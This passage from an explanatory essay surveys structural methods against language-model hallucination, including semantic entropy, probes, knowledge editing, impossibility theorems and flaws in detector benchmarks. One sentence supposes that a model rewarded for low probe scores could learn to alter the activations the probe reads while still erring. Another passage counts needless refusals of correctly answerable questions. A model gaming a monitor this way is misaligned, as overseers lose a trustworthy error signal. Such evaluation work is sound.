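where *pₖ* is the share of answers in group *k*. Suppose five attempts to give a minor painter's birth year produce "1871", "He was born in 1871", "In 1871", "1874" and "1869". The first three have the same meaning, so the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy is:

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.95

These are the values for some other possible results:

| Five sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
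|---|---|
| All agree | 0 |
| Four agree, one differs | 0.50 |
| Three agree, two others differ from them and each other | 0.95 |
| All differ | 1.61 |

A developer can use this as a gate by setting an entropy limit above which the system declines to answer or runs a search. With a limit of 0.7, the system would withhold the painter's birth year, but it would give the year if four of the five attempts had agreed.

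The method misses consistent errors because five identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero, as do five identical right ones, and taking more samples wouldn't help. It can also raise false alarms when a question has many right answers. A model asked to name a river in Ohio might correctly name five different ones and get the highest possible uncertainty score.

A probe looks for signs of error inside the network instead. It is a small classifier that takes the model's activations, the numbers passing through the network, and estimates the probability that an answer is false. To train one, researchers ask the model many questions with known answers, record its activations, and label each answer right or wrong. The simplest kind of probe calculates:

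*P*(false) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

Here *h* is the list of activations, and *w* and *b* are the weights and the constant that the probe learns. For example, with two activations of 2 and −1, weights of 1 and 0.5, and a constant of −0.5, the sum is 1 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 0.5 = 1, which gives a 73% probability that the answer is false. A real probe typically uses thousands of activations, but it adds very little computation because the model has already calculated them and doesn't need to answer again.

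A probe could in principle catch an error that the model repeats every time, if the activations differ when the model is guessing. But a model that has learned a popular misconception as thoroughly as a true fact may show no difference. A probe also learns whatever separates the right and wrong answers in its training set, which may be the subject or difficulty of the question. Like Qiu and colleagues' fine-tuned checkers, it could then fail on unfamiliar material. Outsiders can't use probes or attention-based detectors on closed models.

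### Changes to the network itself

Researchers have built and tested networks without attention, but none guarantees true output. In tests by Sadi and colleagues, Mamba models copied planted falsehoods less often than attention-based models but were no better at recalling obscure facts.

Another approach, knowledge editing, changes a particular fact by editing a trained network's parameters. ROME can correct a single error this way, but Ackermann and Emanuilov note that knowledge-editing methods struggle to make many changes and to keep related facts consistent. If an edit changed a company's chief executive, for example, the model might still name the old one when asked who runs the company's board meetings. Somebody also has to find the error before it can be edited.

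More ambitious designs are still proposals. In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, Ackermann and Emanuilov call for "truth-constrained" architectures that could withhold an answer when they have no basis for one. They imagine a network in which the order of historical events would rule out some continuations, so it could never describe Aristotle as learning from Galileo. The system they later built and tested, the Licensing Oracle, leaves the network unchanged.

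Such a network would still need the facts. To rule out a meeting between two obscure engineers, it would have to have learned when each of them lived. If the training text never gave their dates, the network could not apply a rule about time. It could decline to answer, but only if it detected that the dates were missing, which is also what training for abstention tries to achieve.

### What still depends on training

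Most structural alternatives still rely on a trained model at some point. How much this matters depends on whether software applies the check to every answer or the model chooses when and how to use it.

| Method | What the software enforces | What depends on a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Usually nothing | When to search, which pages to trust and how to report them |
| Database checker | Blocks claims that aren't in the database | Writing the answer and extracting its claims |
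| Proof checker | Rejects invalid proofs | Finding a proof and stating the theorem |
| Semantic entropy | Blocks answers that vary too much | How much the answers vary |
| Probe | Blocks answers with high scores | The internal signal that the probe uses |

Proof checkers are the most independent of the model. A worse-trained model would produce fewer proofs, but the checker would still reject invalid ones. Web search is the least independent. In OpenAI's tests with a broken search tool, whether users learned about the problem depended on the model.

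Training can also weaken a check even when software always applies it. Preference training can make wrong answers more consistent, which lets more of them past a limit on semantic entropy. If a developer rewarded a model for low scores from a probe, the model might learn to change the activations that the probe uses and still make the same errors. Training that made answers vaguer could weaken a database checker, because a phrase like "a fairly long river" contains little for the software to look up.

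A developer could make web search more independent by having the software search for every question and block any sentence that the results don't support. But deciding whether a passage supports a sentence usually takes another language model, which can also make mistakes.

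## What would a structural alternative have to demonstrate?

A structural alternative would have to give fewer false answers than an ordinary model that answers the same share of questions, and its developers would have to show that the structure caused the improvement. It wouldn't have to be perfect, since mathematical results rule out a model that answers every possible question correctly. Those results still allow systems that rarely err or that decline when they have no basis for an answer.

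Some of the necessary tests, such as comparing methods at equal coverage, checking them against simple baselines and evaluating them on new datasets, come from published research. Others, such as counting needless refusals and setting a minimum number of trials, follow from the definitions of the measures and basic statistics.

### What the impossibility results rule out

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, prove that no computer program can be right about everything. They imagine a world in which every question has exactly one correct answer and a model can learn from any number of question-and-answer pairs. Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models and all the questions, then choose the correct answers so that the first model is wrong on the first question, the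 second model on the second question, and so on. With three models and numerical answers, it could look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 4 | **2** | 9 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 2 | **8** |
| Correct answer | 5 | 3 | 9 |

Each correct answer is one more than the number in bold above it, so every model makes at least one mistake. A similar construction makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions.

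Xu and colleagues prove their theorem by choosing correct answers that differ from the models' answers, so the proof doesn't show that models must get ordinary questions wrong. They also give more natural examples, such as listing every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet. The list doubles in length with each extra letter, so a model with limited computing time must fail once *n* is large enough. The theorem covers only models that learn from question-and-answer pairs alone. Xu and colleagues say it doesn't apply to a model that gets information from a database or another outside source, as many structural alternatives do.

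*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves the earlier version of the theorem that ties a calibrated model's minimum error rate to the share of facts seen only once in training. Like the later version, it assumes accurate training text and facts that follow no pattern. It also assumes that documents are independent and state at most one fact each, that the model writes without a prompt, and that no unseen fact is far more probable than the rest. Kalai and Vempala say their result doesn't make hallucination inevitable. They see no statistical reason for errors in arithmetic or about facts that appear repeatedly. They also see none for errors about a supplied text, because a system that can compare its claims with the text can remove the false ones.

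### Rare errors and refusals

A system can fail on infinitely many questions and still fail very rarely. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A system that fails on every question after the twentieth would fail only about once in every million questions asked.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove a formal version of this observation in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They show that enough accurate training data can make the probability of an error as small as desired, whatever the correct answers are and whichever questions people ask. Their proof uses a program that memorises its training answers and returns a blank for any other question.

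The training questions must come from the same mix that users ask, and the number needed can be enormous. If nearly all questions had up to 20 characters, chosen from 26 letters and a space, the formula in the proof would require more than 10³⁰ examples. Suzuki and colleagues don't propose building such a program. They conclude that frequent errors in practice must come from the data or the algorithm, not from the kind of limit that diagonalisation reveals.

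Abstention makes false answers much easier to avoid. If a blank counted as "I don't know", the memorising program would never state a falsehood, however little data it had. Xu and colleagues' proof works by contradicting a model's answers, and they acknowledge that a model that never answers never hallucinates. Declining to answer also weakens Kalai and Vempala's bound, as it does the later theorem. It is therefore reasonable to demand very few false answers from a structural alternative, but only if its testers also report how many questions it answers.

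### Comparing systems at the same coverage

Suppose System A answers all of 100 questions and gets 20 wrong, while System B answers 60 of them and gets 3 wrong. B's error rate is 5% and A's is 20%, but B may only be better at declining. We can check this by counting only the 60 answers A is most confident about. B is better at this coverage only if A gets more than 3 of those wrong.

A risk-coverage curve extends this comparison to every level of coverage. Risk is the share of given answers that are wrong. To draw A's curve, testers rank its answers by confidence, withhold the least confident first, and recalculate the risk each time. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a 2010 paper by El-Yaniv and Wiener for a closely related curve, which plots accuracy against the share of questions declined.

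The table shows three possible curves for A, with the number of wrong answers and the risk at each level.

| Questions answered | Confidence is informative | Confidence is weakly informative | Confidence is uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 (0%) | 2 (10%) | 4 (20%) |
| 40 | 1 (2.5%) | 5 (12.5%) | 8 (20%) |
| 60 | 2 (3.3%) | 9 (15%) | 12 (20%) |
| 80 | 8 (10%) | 14 (17.5%) | 16 (20%) |
| 100 | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) |

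When its confidence scores are informative, A makes 2 errors on 60 questions and performs better than B, so a developer could get better results from a simple confidence limit than from the new system. A makes 9 errors and performs worse than B when the scores are only weakly informative. The scores don't have to be calibrated, since only their order affects the curve.

If B's coverage is adjustable, testers should draw its curve too, because the curves might cross. If they do, a hospital that needs answers to only the safest 30% of questions could prefer a different system from a search company that wants to answer 90%.

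### Isolating the structural part

A structural alternative often brings extra data, extra computation and permission to decline, any of which could reduce errors without the new structure. Suppose a chatbot looks up facts in a database, writes an answer and blocks any claim that the database doesn't support. To measure what the blocking adds, its developers could compare it with these versions:

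| Version | What it controls for |
|---|---|
| Same model, told to decline when unsure | Permission to decline |
| Same model with the database text in its prompt but no blocking | Extra information |
| Same model using the most common of several answers, at equal computing cost | Extra computation |
| Full system, but with the least confident answers blocked instead, in equal number | Lower coverage |

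If the full system does no better than the last version, the database check adds nothing beyond what the model's own confidence could provide. Sadi and colleagues' experiments are good examples of such controls. One replaced attention while keeping the training data fixed, and a separate study tested whether a wrong fact worked as well as the correct one.

Rewording the question is another useful control. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, distinguish errors that disappear under some equivalent wording, instruction or sampling setting from errors that persist under all of them. If rewording is enough to get the right answer, the model didn't need a database for that question. They recommend about ten rewordings, because adding more made little difference to the classification. Of the 91 papers on hallucination they reviewed, 15% concluded that models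 needed outside knowledge, and most of those (11% of the total) had not checked whether rewording would help.

Kim and colleagues then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors on two small models. Only methods that used outside knowledge corrected a substantial share of the persistent errors they detected, and even they corrected only about 20%. Adding information doesn't help unless it includes the missing fact, so a developer should check whether the retrieved text contains the answer.

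### How tests of detectors mislead

Some structural alternatives rely on a detector that withholds answers likely to be false, but published detector scores are often hard to trust. *Mycelium* (2026) points out that researchers use "hallucination detection" for methods that they train and test on substantially different problems. *OpenHalDet* (2026) tries to make comparisons fairer by running 16 detectors on 17 datasets under one procedure.

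The marking method can inflate the scores. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines ROUGE, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. Researchers often count an answer as false if it scores below 0.3. If the reference is "Paris", the correct reply "The capital of France is the city of Paris" scores only 0.2, because most of its words aren't in the reference.

The paper compared marking by ROUGE with marking by a language model, which agreed much better with human judgements. With Mistral-7B on real search queries, the detection score for perplexity, a measure based on word probabilities, fell from 85% under ROUGE to 58% under the language model's marking. The score for semantic entropy fell from 84% to 73%. Guessing would score 50%. The choice of marking mattered much less for Llama 3.1 8B, where perplexity scored 71% under ROUGE and 70% under the language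 model's marking.

Average answer length alone scored 71–72% across three datasets, close to semantic entropy's 73–77%. In another experiment, repeating sentences in the answers without changing their content raised a ROUGE-based detection score from 85% to 96%.

The language model's marking was also flawed because it counted refusals as hallucinations, so a detector could earn credit for flagging "I don't know", which readers don't need to be warned about. Kim and colleagues found that seven uncertainty-based detectors gave their highest average scores to cases where the model had admitted uncertainty. When prompts invited the models to say "I don't know", persistent errors fell from 36% to 4% of the questions the models had got wrong. The detectors missed half of the remaining persistent errors, compared with about a third before. Developers should therefore test a detector on a model that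 already declines when unsure, since the remaining errors may be the hardest to catch.

The text in a dataset can also reveal which answers are false. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors on six datasets, four of which put both a correct and a false answer in the prompt. On one of these, HaluEval, a program that only compared the text of the two answers scored 98%. A detector that read the model's activations scored 96%, but only 62% when the model wrote its own answers.

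On the two datasets of freely written answers, most detectors did little better than chance, though two probes trained on labelled examples scored 91% on one of the datasets. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say that every method scored between 43% and 57% on the other, RAGTruth, but their results table lists one at 78%, so it is doubtful that every method failed there.

RAGTruth combines three tasks with very different error rates. For Llama 2 7B, 86% of responses that turned structured data into text contained hallucinations, compared with 52% of answers to questions and 46% of summaries. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues showed that a rule flagging every response to the structured-data task scored 71%, close to the best published detector's 75%. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination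 Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) describes another shortcut. If a dataset's answer key omits some correct answers to broad questions, a detector can learn to flag broad questions without learning anything about what the model knows.

### New topics, long conversations and missing inputs

Dubanowska and colleagues recommend training or tuning a detector on one dataset and testing it on another. When they did this, every method they studied performed close to chance. They also recommend comparing detectors with simple rules and basic probes, and checking that a detector still works when a sentence is negated.

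To test a whole system, testers should choose new topics after its developers have finished adjusting it. For example, they could ask a system built on a database of rivers about bridges. It may reasonably answer fewer of these questions, but the risk among its answers should stay low.

Long conversations need separate tests because an early mistake can affect later replies. Testers could plant a false statement in the third message and ask a question in the thirtieth whose answer depends on it. They could then compare the model's answer with the one it gives in the same conversation without the false statement.

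Testers could check whether the system detects the loss of its source by deleting a tenth of the database, switching off the search tool or supplying an empty attachment. The correct response is usually to report the problem. Testers could also replace some current entries with outdated ones.

### Errors that change form

A lower error rate can hide new problems, so testers should compare the old and new systems question by question. This invented example shows what happens to 100 answerable questions when a developer adds a checker:

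| Original answer | Now right | Now wrong | Now declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (80) | 66 | 2 | 12 |
| Wrong (20) | 5 | 4 | 11 |
| Total | 71 | 6 | 23 |

Wrong answers fall from 20 to 6, but the new system corrects only 5 of the old errors and refuses to answer 12 questions that the original answered correctly. Those refusals may be acceptable in a pharmacy but very annoying in a general chatbot.

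Testers would also need to check whether the cited pages support the answers. If 10 of the 71 right answers cited pages that didn't support them, those answers would still be true, but readers couldn't verify them from the sources given. If the assistant uses tools, testers should also compare its reports with the session log.

### How many trials are enough?

A test without errors doesn't show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of *n* independent correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

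(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system gives n answers without an error, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 answers without an error, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. A claim that the rate is below 0.1% needs about 3,000 answers without an error, or about 4,700 if one is wrong. A system that answers 60% of questions would need about 5,000 questions to produce 3,000 answers. Even a perfect result on all 595 questions in the Licensing Oracle's philosophy test would leave an upper bound of about 0.5%.

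The trials must be independent and resemble the intended use. A hundred conversations with 30 replies each aren't 3,000 independent trials, because one misunderstanding can cause errors in many replies in the same conversation.

Comparisons also need enough data. If two systems were equally reliable and their errors independent, a gap at least as large as 9 errors versus 3 in 60 answers each would occur by chance about one time in eight. With the same error rates over 600 answers each, or 90 errors versus 30, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

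A proof checker doesn't need such trials for the proofs it accepts, but the step that translates ordinary questions into formal statements does.

### Cost

A check that works may still be too slow or expensive to use. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that one probe added about 0.1 seconds per answer and another added 1.2 seconds, while a method based on repeated answers needed ten more runs of the model. Jackson and colleagues measure the total price of running each model on their test, including the reasoning text, because models given the same questions can use very different amounts of computation.

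If a check costs one cent per answer and reduces errors from 5 to 1 per 100 answers, each avoided error costs 25 cents. That would be cheap for legal advice and perhaps too expensive for a free trivia app. The developer should also compare the check with spending the same money on a stronger model. If people have to handle the questions that the system declines, the cost should include their time.

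### Applying the tests to training

Behavioural methods should face the same tests, and the published evidence for them is also incomplete. Chen and colleagues' training greatly reduced Qwen3-8B's wrong answers on PopQA, but it also halved the model's coverage. The totals alone don't show whether training worked better than withholding the original model's low-confidence answers. To match the trained model at the same coverage, the original would have to discard about half of its answers while losing only about 12% of its right ones. That is possible, but it would require a good confidence signal.

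Wei and colleagues did better on controls and transfer, because they compared rewards that differed only in the score given to refusals and tested the models on datasets not used in training.

Company announcements are usually harder to assess. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 are strong evidence that the whole system improved, but outsiders can't tell from them how much each change in training contributed. A developer deciding whether to invest in better training or an outside check needs to know this, though a user choosing a chatbot may not care.
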